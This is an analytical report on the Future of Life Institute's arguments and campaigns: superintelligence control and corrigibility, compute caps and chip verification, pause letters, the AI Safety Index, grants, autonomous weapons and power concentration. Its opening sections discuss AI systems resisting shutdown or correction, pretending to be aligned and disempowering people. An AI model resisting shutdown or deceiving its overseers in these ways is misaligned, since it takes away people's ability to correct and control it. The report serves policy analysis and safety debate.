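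The speed argument therefore doesn't rule out a limited form of control, if the system leaves the switch alone. Researchers call this property corrigibility, meaning that an agent cooperates with correction and shutdown even when it has an incentive to resist. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* describes whether a system capable of resisting can be corrigible as an open research question. Aguirre is more confident, writing in his essay that the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact". In a footnote he concedes that the formal results are less thorough than ordinary mathematics, and he hopes that very different methods could produce a system with provable safety properties. Yampolskiy (2020), a computer scientist whose later book Aguirre cites, claims only that people can't *fully* control advanced AI, which is much easier to defend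 because people don't fully control companies or governments either.

AI companies hope to close the gap by using each generation of models to help align the next. Aguirre replies by extending his fern analogy. The fern charms a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Every step may seem to work, but the company will serve the fern only as far as its executives care about ferns. The analogy works only if no one in the chain can check the work of the person above. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so the companies' plan could work for tasks where that is true. Aguirre makes a stronger point when he says that the plan has had far less scrutiny than its importance calls for.

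Some critics accept that AI systems will become powerful but question what would follow. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power and asks whether people would then lose theirs. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that even a misaligned AGI would probably cooperate with people or avoid them, because mutually powerful agents often end up doing so. That argument is strongest while both sides are powerful, and Aguirre argues that people soon wouldn't be. He also allows that a world of uncontrolled AI might be a good one to live in, but objects that it "wouldn't be our world". This objection is about who ought to be in charge, so it would stand even if the forecast of harm were wrong.

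Loss of control may also begin before AI reaches superintelligence, where FLI draws its line. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as people's ability to set and achieve goals, not as command over a machine. By that definition, people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and could have been doing so for a long time. A ban on superintelligence alone would not address this.

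The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for a bleak 2025 scenario of AI development, thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down, and it wants to delay it to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. Aguirre answers that not building it is comparatively easy, because building it takes enormous effort and money. The two proposals are similar in practice, because FLI's 15-year moratorium, counted from 2024 or 2025, would also end around 2040.

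### Limits on computing power

Aguirre wants to enforce his limits through the computing hardware that AI needs. Software crosses borders freely, but very few companies can make advanced AI chips. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures the vast majority. Governments could require chips that report their use, connect only to approved chips or stop working when a licence lapses. They could also check where a chip is by timing its reply to a signed message. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the sender.

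Aguirre proposes two hard caps on AI computation. The first limits the total used for training and all other computation that contributed to an output to 10^27 operations, more than any AI system had used as of March 2025. The second limits a running system to 10^20 operations a second. He estimates that 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second are enough to produce text at human speed, but reasoning models need far more. OpenAI's o3 probably used 10^21 to 10^22 operations on puzzles that people solve in 10 to 100 seconds, or about 10^20 for each second a person would take. Under the cap, a system as inefficient as o3 would thus think at about human speed, and a more efficient one would think faster.

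The total cap also limits how long an AI agent can work alone, because the count stops only where a person significantly changed the input. An agent running at the speed limit would reach the cap of 10^27 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, even without counting its training.

Below the caps, the rules depend on how many of the three properties a system has:

| System | Before training | Before release |
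|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three (AGI) | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, with an off switch nobody can remove |
| Over either cap | Banned until an international agreement lifts the cap | Banned on the same terms |

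A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. The table is milder than the essay's slogan of closing "the Gates" to AGI, because a developer that proved it could control an AGI could legally build one below the caps. Aguirre expects liability to discourage most attempts. Developers of AGI would be liable for harm even without fault, and everyone involved in a system would share that liability. Executives could face criminal charges for the worst misconduct. Companies could avoid the strict regime by showing that their system is weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable.

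He calls what remains "Tool AI" and thinks it could deliver nearly everything people want from AGI, though cures for diseases would take longer. He accepts this drawback but says waiting preserves the option of building AGI later, whereas a mistake might be permanent. People who die in the meantime can't benefit from that option, so the argument depends on how likely one thinks a permanent mistake is.

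The caps would also become less effective over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable models, a fixed cap would loosen tenfold about every two and a half years. An international agency could lower the cap to compensate, but as hardware got cheaper, the lower cap would apply to more and more ordinary computers. Aguirre acknowledges both problems and presents the caps as a way to gain time. The caps would also do little against a dangerous system that needed less computation than they allow. In his August 2025 article *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, for the online magazine AI Frontiers, he argued that once AGI is widely released, whether deliberately or through a breach, any guardrails are effectively gone.

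### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

FLI's demands have changed more than its argument. In its open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, FLI called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about a week earlier. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. FLI didn't ask for a halt to AI development in general.

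No leading lab announced such a pause. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said a few weeks later that his company wasn't training GPT-5 at the time, but that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. FLI's *2023 Annual Report* says the letter gathered more than 33,000 signatures and started a global conversation about AI risk. It links that conversation to the tougher EU rules, the hearings in the US Congress and the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. FLI's claim to have influenced the summit is stronger than its claim about the EU rules. It sent recommendations before the summit, and the organisers adopted one of them, a meeting every six months, whereas the EU had proposed its AI Act in 2021, two years before the letter.

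In October 2025 FLI published the Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and five Nobel laureates, according to the press release in FLI's *Media room*. Tens of thousands of people had signed by the end of the year.

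The release also cited an FLI survey of 2,000 US adults to argue that Americans don't want superintelligence. In the survey, 64% said developers shouldn't build superhuman AI until they have proved it safe and controllable, or shouldn't build it at all. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. Few respondents are likely to have thought much about the topic before, so their answers probably depend a good deal on how FLI described superhuman AI.

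The table sets the main demands side by side.

| Date | What would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
| 2024 | Superintelligence | At least 15 years |
| October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |
| September 2026 | The most dangerous capabilities, above all self-improvement | No end date |

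A fixed pause made sense if safety only required protocols that experts could write in half a year. Aguirre's argument implies that it requires a scientific result, which nobody can schedule, so the Statement sets conditions instead of a fixed period. The change also made the demand easier to sign. The 2023 letter would have stopped the next product of every leading lab, while the Statement leaves chatbots and medical AI alone, so people who disagree about nearly everything else can support it. But the Statement doesn't say who would judge whether a consensus exists or how anyone would detect a violation. Aguirre's caps are one answer to the problem of detection.

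By 2026 the labs themselves were asking to slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that month that Altman agreed with the general aim. Both men briefed the UN Security Council on September 23.

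FLI responded the next day. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the calls for pacing but said that the situation needed practical solutions. He asked every country to do four things:

- License AI systems, so that companies have to guarantee control and safety both before development and before release.
- Make AI companies liable in general, and their executives criminally liable for significant harm.
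- Halt the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.
- Shut companies out of the market if they can't meet basic safety requirements.

Licensing and liability come almost unchanged from the 2025 essay, but the list leaves out the computing caps. The demand about self-improvement would now affect work already under way, since Amodei wrote in his own essay that such improvement was starting across the industry. Four days later Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, called for pressure on companies to limit self-improvement immediately. FLI's main disagreement with the labs is about who decides, as Amodei wants companies to coordinate and let evaluators in, while FLI wants governments to be able to refuse permission. FLI has also widened its appeal to the general public with the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026.

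### The AI Safety Index

FLI also publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies. The first edition came out in December 2024, and several have followed, including one for summer 2026. FLI's staff collect evidence on each company, mostly from public documents and a questionnaire, and a panel of outside researchers and governance experts assigns US-style letter grades. The 2025 editions covered six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The existential safety grade depends largely on whether a company has a credible plan for controlling the kind of AI it says it wants to build.

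In the Summer 2025 edition of FLI's AI Safety Index, Anthropic came first overall with a C+, and no company scored above a D for existential safety. Google DeepMind objected that the grades didn't take all its safety work into account. The objection is partly fair, because the index relies on published evidence, so a careful company that publishes little can score below a careless one that publishes a lot. Companies can fix this by answering the index's questionnaire, but several didn't.

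Two other problems are harder to fix. FLI doesn't believe anyone currently knows how to control superintelligence, so a company that plans to build it can hardly score well on existential safety. Low grades in that domain reflect FLI's argument more than they test it, although they do record that the companies have published no convincing answer. The graders also aren't entirely independent of FLI. Stuart Russell, a member of the first panel, leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which received an FLI grant in 2023. The overall grades are most useful for comparing companies with each other and over time.

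### Fellowships and research grants

On June 3, 2021, about three weeks after Buterin gave away his tokens, FLI announced a $25 million grants programme for reducing existential risk. The main new schemes were fellowships, named after Buterin, for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in technical AI existential safety.

FLI counts two kinds of work as AI existential safety research. The first is analysis of the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, and of the research that could reduce that risk. The second is technical work that could, if successful, help reduce the risk to extremely low levels, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and formal verification. Making AI systems more competent in general doesn't count on its own, and neither does work on lesser harms,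 such as unfair algorithms, unless it is part of a plan to reduce existential risk. This definition guards directly against the relabelling that worried Open Philanthropy in the 2015 round.

FLI offered doctoral fellows their tuition, a stipend of up to $40,000 a year and $10,000 a year for research costs. Postdoctoral fellows received $80,000 a year and up to $10,000 for costs. At those rates, a five-year doctorate costs up to $250,000 before tuition. In 2023, the program's second year, FLI named only four fellows: the doctoral students Yawen Duan, Caspar Oesterheld and Kayo Yin, and the postdoctoral researcher Peter Park. Park later led a survey of AI systems that deceive people, which is directly relevant to Aguirre's claim that a system can pretend to be aligned.

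Larger sums went to organisations. The 2023 annual report lists 16 grants worth $8.6 million in total, and five of them, worth $4.6 million, paid mainly for technical safety research:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | $1,858,000 | Safety research too large for universities or unprofitable for companies |
| Alignment Research Center | $1,401,000 | Tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models |
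| Redwood Research | $500,000 | Alignment techniques that might work on superhuman systems |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $481,000 | Support for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on provably beneficial AI |
| Ought | $358,000 | Ways to supervise how AI reasons as well as what it produces |

Most of the other 11 grants paid for policy, strategy and education. FLI can't have funded all 16 itself in 2023, because only about $3.4 million of its own grants that year went to recipients other than the Lightcone Foundation. At least $5 million of the $8.6 million must have come from another source, probably the donor-advised fund in Silicon Valley, or been paid in another year.

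FLI's grant to the Alignment Research Center fits its argument best. The center's testing team became METR later in 2023, which also investigated the Hugging Face attack. FLI said the team aimed to learn how far away dangerous AI is and to create measures that labs could base commitments on. A licensing regime would need such measures, as would any judgement about whether the Statement's conditions have been met. Redwood's work also fits closely, because it concerns techniques that might still work once AI systems are more capable than the people supervising them.

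Most of the technical money went to alignment or general safety research, although Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion* that alignment and control are different and that solving alignment wouldn't deliver control. He sees a possible route to controlled superintelligence through formally verified systems, built with extreme care and expanded gradually. Of the five technical grants, only the one for Russell's centre comes near this approach. None of the 16 grant descriptions mentions secure chips or the measurement of computing power, which his enforcement plan depends on.

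The mismatch exists partly because FLI designed the fellowships four years before Aguirre wrote either text. The section of FLI's grantmaking page about its community of safety researchers still says that the way to a safer future is "not to impede the development of this new technology" but to speed up safety research, which may take decades. FLI now campaigns to impede at least one kind of AI, and Aguirre expects AGI within years.

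FLI has closed the fellowships to new applicants. The last deadlines were November 21, 2025 for doctoral students and January 5, 2026 for postdoctoral researchers. The doctoral deadline also applied to a program on US-China AI governance that FLI added in 2024. A student who started a five-year doctorate after the final round would finish in about 2031, a year after the end of the period in which Aguirre's forecasters gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving.

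## What has FLI done about autonomous weapons, in campaigns and in grants?

FLI began campaigning against autonomous weapons in July 2015, long before it called for a moratorium on superintelligence. Its own staff have done most of the work, through open letters, films and lobbying at the United Nations. It has made few known grants on the subject, and the main weapons research it has funded concerns nuclear war.

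### Why FLI opposes the weapons

FLI's oldest argument against autonomous weapons is that they will be cheap. Its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) predicted that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because they need no rare materials and every significant military power could mass-produce them. Terrorists, warlords and dictators would then get them on the black market. Jones (2021), in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped*, argued that low cost would matter more than it does for rifles, because an army that buys twice as many guns also has to recruit twice as many soldiers to fire them, while one person could launch a swarm of any size. FLI therefore counts small armed drones as potential weapons of mass destruction. Facial recognition would also let attackers pick out victims by ethnicity, age or dress.

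Other arguments concern weapons that do things their owners don't want. Jones (2020) argued in *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* that no training data can capture the confusion of war, and that armies will deliberately make their weapons hard for an enemy to predict. When two such systems meet, neither side can forecast the result, and both systems may act before a commander can step in. FLI's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) calls the possible outcome a "flash war". FLI's main evidence is a wargame by RAND, an American think tank, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The result is a reason for concern, but a wargame can't show how often such escalation would happen in a real crisis.

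The weapons could also make it unclear who is responsible for a killing. A court can convict a commander who deploys a weapon to commit a crime, but punishing an operator for unforeseeable actions by the weapon would be legally difficult and arguably unfair. A commander could exploit this difficulty by blaming the weapon for a massacre he intended.

| Argument | Source of the harm |
|---|---|
| One person can kill many people cheaply | Human misuse of weapons that work |
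| Attackers can select victims by group | Human misuse of weapons that work |
| Governments go to war more easily because they risk fewer soldiers | Human choice |
| Machines escalate a conflict faster than people can stop it | Loss of control |
| Weapons behave unpredictably on the battlefield | Loss of control |
| Nobody is clearly responsible for a death | Both |

Better engineering would reduce some of these dangers and increase others. A drone that reliably tells soldiers from civilians would be less likely to break the laws of war by mistake, but FLI points out in its guide that it would also be a better tool for a government that wanted to wipe out one ethnic group. This is FLI's best answer to people who expect precise weapons to make war more humane. FLI also cites RAND's finding about escalation against the claim that autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians. That answer is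 weaker, because a weapon could make wars more likely to escalate and still kill fewer civilians in each attack.

Loss of control here means only that a weapon is out of radio contact or too fast for anyone to correct. This is narrower than in Aguirre's essays, and the weapon doesn't need goals of its own or a reason to resist shutdown. FLI also argues that an algorithm shouldn't decide to end a human life because it can't understand that life's value. This moral objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

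In 2020 FLI added that work on autonomous weapons would be practice for dealing with more powerful AI. Jones called the weapons an early test of whether countries can avoid an AI arms race, and thought that if countries failed, it would be nearly impossible to see how they could avoid a reckless race to artificial general intelligence. A treaty on superintelligence would be easier to enforce than one on autonomous weapons, because Aguirre's plan for limiting superintelligence relies on a few companies that make advanced chips, whereas FLI's complaint about the weapons is that anyone can get the parts. But if the leading military powers refuse limits on drones because they want an advantage, they may refuse limits on superintelligence for the same reason.

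### Letters and a pledge

FLI announced the 2015 letter on July 28 at the opening of IJCAI, a large international AI conference. The letter called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It did not cover cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones. It compared AI researchers to chemists and biologists, most of whom have no wish to build weapons, and warned that AI weapons could turn the public against the whole field.

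The letter now has 34,378 signatures. FLI read from it at a UN meeting in August 2018 on behalf of nearly 4,000 AI and robotics researchers, so most of the signatures probably come from outside those fields.

In July 2018 FLI moved from asking governments to act to asking signatories to restrict themselves. Those who signed its pledge promised not to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or help anyone else do so. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the launch, according to *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018). They included Google DeepMind, its co-founder Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. FLI's project page, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, now gives the total as 5,218.

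Tegmark praised the pledge's signatories for "shifting from talk to action", but most of them gave up little because they had no plans to make autonomous weapons. FLI's guide for diplomats names five manufacturers (Anduril, Norinco, STM, Elbit Systems and the Kalashnikov Group), and the press release lists none of them among the prominent signatories. The pledge could still make it harder for arms companies to hire AI researchers. A 2019 letter for health workers drew far fewer signatures, with 276.

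### Three films and an argument about one of them

FLI made the film *Slaughterbots* with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, and showed it in November 2017 alongside UN weapons talks in Geneva. In it, a company executive presents a tiny drone that carries an explosive charge and recognises faces. News reports then show unknown attackers using such drones to kill US senators, as well as students who had shared a political video online. Russell says at the end that the film only combines and miniaturises existing technologies. The film soon had more than two million views.

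Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, attacked the film in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that December, in an article called *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"*. He argued that its scenario depends on four assumptions:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones for use as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
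- Governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks.

Scharre considered these assumptions doubtful at best. He thought governments would develop countermeasures, and that even simple physical barriers would stop a very small drone. He thought the film was propaganda and a poor basis for policy, though he did not dismiss the problem of autonomous weapons.

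Russell, Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Tegmark replied in the same magazine in January 2018. They said they made the film because years of articles and talks had left many people picturing robots from science fiction. They also disputed the assumptions, arguing that armies routinely buy weapons in enormous numbers, that assault rifles have reached armed groups all over the world, and that nobody had shown a reliable defence against a swarm. They added that a swarm would let a small group carry out an attack that used to need a large organisation.

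Scharre's criticism is strongest against the scale of the attacks in the film, since all four assumptions would have to hold for terrorists to kill thousands of people. FLI's case for a treaty doesn't depend on attacks that large. A state could murder its opponents with a few dozen drones, without mass production or a black market, and its targets might have no defence ready. FLI chose the most frightening version of its argument, which helped the film to spread but made the argument easier to criticise.

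The 2021 sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, came out shortly before a major UN conference on weapons. It showed several attacks on civilians, by criminals as well as political groups, so the story depended less on one perfectly organised plot. It ended with a call for states to ban weapons that target people.

FLI made a short film about a different danger, *Artificial Escalation* (2023), with the production company Space Film & VFX. In the film, the United States and China have put AI into their nuclear command systems. As FLI's *Annual Report 2023* summarises the plot, a disaster strikes and US, Chinese and Taiwanese commanders find that everything moves too fast for them to understand, let alone stop. Nobody needs to be malicious for this to happen. FLI was applying its "flash war" argument to nuclear weapons, and Aguirre later made the same argument about speed when discussing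 chief executives.

### What drones have done in recent wars

Recent wars support FLI's claim that armed drones would become cheap and common, but it is less clear whether machines now choose whom to kill. In 2024 FLI wrote that independently verified accounts of autonomous weapons in combat were limited. It also cited reports that cheap, widely available parts had let Ukrainian start-ups quickly build drones that track and attack targets by themselves.

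Many of the drones in Ukraine are only partly autonomous. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), a Hungarian article that draws on the Guardian, describes "last-mile" systems in which AI takes over steering for the final approach. This is useful because an enemy often jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot. If a person has picked the target, the drone falls outside FLI's definition, but the definition is hard to enforce because a software update could let the same drone pick the target too.

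Two news accounts from November 2026 disagree about whether anyone has crossed that line. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* cited New York Times reporting that Russia was testing and deploying drones that strike without an operator's final decision, and said that one had killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July. Both could be broadly right if most drones still have pilots and a few no longer do. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) supports this reading. Activists told its reporter that drones had struck independently in some instances but that there had been no widespread rollout.

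FLI is less cautious. After the November 2026 talks, Tegmark said in FLI's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that slaughterbots "are killing innocent civilians and proliferating to bad actors". If the reporting is correct, the Zaporizhzhia strike supports his claim about civilians. But the wars have not produced anything like the swarm massacres in the films. Scharre also has some support from the front, where both armies hang nets over roads and vehicles to catch drones. The nets haven't ended the danger, though. Civilians in Ukraine told reporters that drones hunt them on their way to shops and schools.

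Some of the worst documented harm comes from AI systems that FLI's treaty might not cover. Israel has used AI to draw up target lists in Gaza. During the US war on Iran, American forces used AI to find and rank targets for air strikes, and Pentagon investigators found excessive reliance on Palantir's Maven AI system alongside flawed intelligence and outdated images. These weapons aren't autonomous, because a person formally approves the attack, but a person who approves a machine's suggestions without checking them has little real control. Aguirre describes the same drift away from human control in companies and armies. Whether a treaty would help depends on how strictly it defines "meaningful human control".

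### What FLI wants from a treaty

In 2020 FLI's stated ideal was a legally binding ban on all autonomous weapons. Jones already doubted that the UN talks would deliver one and listed partial measures that FLI could support in the meantime, such as national laws, reviews of new weapons and political declarations. FLI now asks for a two-tier treaty. States would ban weapons that target people, are highly unpredictable or work beyond meaningful human control, and would regulate all other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting where and for how long they may operate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants much the same.

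This change mostly reflects a broader definition rather than a retreat. The 2020 position exempted missile defence by not counting it as an autonomous weapon. FLI's current definition includes systems that attack objects, so FLI needs a category for acceptable systems.

States have negotiated mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons with indiscriminate or needlessly cruel effects. It works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and it holds a review conference every five years. The dates up to 2023 in this table follow FLI's guide, except for the sixth review conference, which the guide dates a year too late.

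| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | CCW members agree to discuss autonomous weapons |
| May 2014 | First meeting of experts |
| November 2019 | Members adopt 11 non-binding guiding principles |
| December 2021 | Sixth review conference ends without binding rules |
| November 2023 | First UN General Assembly resolution, with 164 states in favour, 5 against and 8 abstaining |
| September 2026 | CCW expert group adopts its final report by consensus |
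| October 2026 | 163 states back a General Assembly committee resolution that calls for negotiations |
| November 2026 | Seventh review conference extends the talks for two years |

FLI's most concrete influence on the talks came in 2023, when it advised Costa Rica's government on a regional conference where more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for the urgent negotiation of a treaty. FLI says the event triggered later conferences in Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Austria. That is probably an overstatement for Luxembourg, which held its conference only two months later and must have started planning earlier. The Costa Rican conference could well have been a model for the others.

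In a 2024 guide meant to win over diplomats new to the subject, FLI counted 119 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, 10 against and 59 undeclared. The 119 included China, which supports a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons "if and when conditions are ripe", so the figure overstates how many states were ready to start negotiating. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Israel, India and the United Kingdom.

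The guide also argues that governments need not wait for tensions to ease before agreeing a treaty, since states agreed the Biological Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War. FLI's 2020 paper says the biological convention did more good than harm even without an enforcement mechanism. However, the Soviet Union signed that convention and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, and software that picks targets would be easier to hide than laboratories.

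### The review conference of November 2026

Campaigners had good reason for hope in 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft text. The expert group's chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on September 4. On September 23, FLI co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the ICRC and The Elders, a group of former leaders. Austria's foreign minister said there that the review conference "must now decide to begin negotiations", according to FLI's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

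Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed that the conference open negotiations on binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel had indicated beforehand that they would oppose these, and the United States suggested taking five years to draft non-binding guidelines instead. The members settled on a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

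Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Tegmark called it an "empty agreement". He is too harsh about the text, since the earlier mandate covered only elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. His pessimism about the outcome is easier to defend, because in 2028 any one of the convention's 128 parties will be able to block whatever the experts draft.

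Tegmark urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere, to an assembly where their voices will be heard", which presumably means the UN General Assembly. FLI had already called the assembly the most likely place for a treaty in its guide, because every UN member belongs to it and no single state has a veto. The closest precedent is the landmine treaty, which states tired of deadlock agreed in Ottawa in the 1990s after leaving the UN process.

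The countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out of a treaty made that way. FLI said in 2020 that it wanted a ban to include "a critical mass of countries leading the development of artificial intelligence", which a treaty without the United States and Russia would lack. FLI can argue that a treaty can change the behaviour of states outside it, since the United States never ratified the landmine treaty but gradually stopped deploying mines and reduced its stockpiles. However, landmines were of limited use to the US military by then, and autonomous drones are becoming more useful every year.

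### What FLI has funded

The clearest example of FLI funding research on autonomous weapons is its 2015 grant for Heather Roff's project on meaningful human control of AI-driven weapons. FLI has also paid partner organisations for films. None of the 16 grants it itemised for 2023, the year of the Costa Rica conference, is for autonomous weapons. Its 2025 accounts don't list grant recipients, so there may be later grants for work on autonomous weapons.

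In 2023 FLI also announced the winners of its first call for research on the humanitarian effects of nuclear war. It committed "millions of dollars" over three years, but its annual report doesn't give a total or the recipients' names. The programme's five topics are nuclear war scenarios, urban fires, crop production, agriculture and global food security, and the ozone layer.

These topics follow the theory of nuclear winter step by step. A war scenario determines which cities burn, and the fires determine how much soot rises into the upper atmosphere. Soot there could block sunlight for years and damage the ozone layer, which would ruin harvests in countries far from the fighting. Estimates of deaths depend heavily on the amount of soot, which scientists disagree about. This research could strengthen the case for disarmament, but it doesn't address whether machines should choose targets.

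FLI also worked with the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which scientists set up in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb. FAS (2026) presented their joint report, *Converging Risks*, in Washington on May 20, 2026, at the end of an 18-month project. Its papers cover subjects including AI in nuclear command, the military's use of AI, cyberattacks, biological risks and artificial general intelligence. The researchers judged each risk by the threat, the vulnerability it could exploit and the consequences. They concluded that AI often makes risks larger and more complicated and leaves less time to respond. FAS announced the partnership without saying how much FLI paid.

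FLI has therefore mostly campaigned on autonomous weapons itself and paid others to study nuclear war. Nuclear weapons are a separate focus area for FLI, so the nuclear grants aren't a substitute for grants on autonomous weapons. The FAS project comes closest to joining the two subjects, since it covers AI in both nuclear and conventional forces.

### Has FLI's effort shrunk since 2023?

FLI doesn't publish its spending by subject, but indirect evidence doesn't suggest that its work on autonomous weapons has declined in absolute terms. One of the 21 people on FLI's 2023 staff list, Anna Hehir, had autonomous weapons in her job title, and in 2026 she was head of military AI governance. Since 2023 FLI has published the diplomats' guide, launched a database of autonomous weapons on sale or in development, and helped to organise the New York forum. It also has a monthly newsletter on the subject.

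FLI's other work has grown much faster. Its total spending rose from $16.3 million in 2023 to $46.2 million in 2025. In November 2026 its website featured four recent projects, none of them specifically about weapons. One was the AI Safety Index, and the other three carried its "pro-human" message to the general public. Most of its published arguments against autonomous weapons date from 2021 or earlier. Autonomous weapons have therefore probably become a smaller part of FLI's work without FLI doing less about them.

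FLI also took a position when the US Department of War, the renamed Defense Department, gave Anthropic an ultimatum in February 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In a statement on February 27, quoted on FLI's website, Tegmark supported Anthropic's limits but objected to leaving them "at the mercy of a company's internal policy". He wanted lawmakers to write the "overwhelmingly popular red lines into law". Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, the AI Guardrails Act, would do roughly that by forbidding AI to decide on its own to kill a target, to carry out mass surveillance of Americans or to launch a nuclear weapon.

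Tegmark's position matches FLI's view on superintelligence, that governments should set the limits and companies shouldn't be free to drop them. It also let FLI back Anthropic's limits without endorsing the company. In November FLI published a statement in which public figures condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can improve itself.

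## What does FLI mean by AI-driven power concentration, and what did its grants on it pay for?

When Tegmark backed Anthropic's limits on military use in February 2026, he objected to surveillance as well as weapons. FLI's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026) calls "Orwellian AI-enabled domestic mass surveillance" an affront to dignity and liberty. FLI had already made surveillance part of a broader argument about AI-driven power concentration in the summer of 2024, when its request for proposals, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, offered up to $4 million for work against it.

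### Three kinds of power and three outcomes

FLI wrote that power could mean any of three things:

- Resources: owning a decisive share of the world's money, labour or materials, or at least being able to exploit it.
- Attention: controlling media narratives, or the algorithms that decide what information people receive.
- Political authority.

Powerful groups have usually had some mix of all three. FLI expects that introducing AI unfairly or carelessly would put most of each into fewer and fewer hands.

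Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs FLI's Futures programme, added to this list in July 2024 in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Emilia Javorsky on how AI Concentrates Power*. She treated labour separately from other resources. Companies now have to hire people, but if AI can do more and more of the work, a single company could control a workforce. She also worried about culture, because the leading models work mainly in English and reflect one set of judgements about what is acceptable. She expects them to push people everywhere towards the same tastes and values.

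The request also describes in more detail the three outcomes FLI groups under power concentration. A surveillance state would watch people and manipulate online debate until democracy collapsed. Under corporate monopoly, whole industries would depend on a few companies that might not share the benefits. In both cases, most people would be economically irrelevant and politically powerless, and there would be "no going back". If no human were in charge, superintelligences could keep gathering resources until they disempowered people or even drove them extinct.

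FLI asserted that these outcomes would be irreversible but gave little argument for this. Past dictatorships and monopolies have ended, often because they needed workers, soldiers or officials who stopped cooperating. The best reason to expect AI-driven ones to last longer is that they would need fewer of these people. But rival states and companies would have AI too, and FLI didn't explain why one group would gain a permanent lead.

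The surveillance outcome also combines two different abuses. *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025), a paper from Oxford, distinguishes a state that collects information about its citizens from one that controls the information reaching them. FLI's picture of a tyrannical government includes both. The Oxford paper sets aside private concentration of power as a separate issue, without claiming that it matters less. Separating state and private power makes practical sense because constitutions, courts and elections restrain a state, while competition law and liability restrain a company. Javorsky keeps them together because a technology monopoly could run the surveillance itself. Its surveillance could also extend across national borders.

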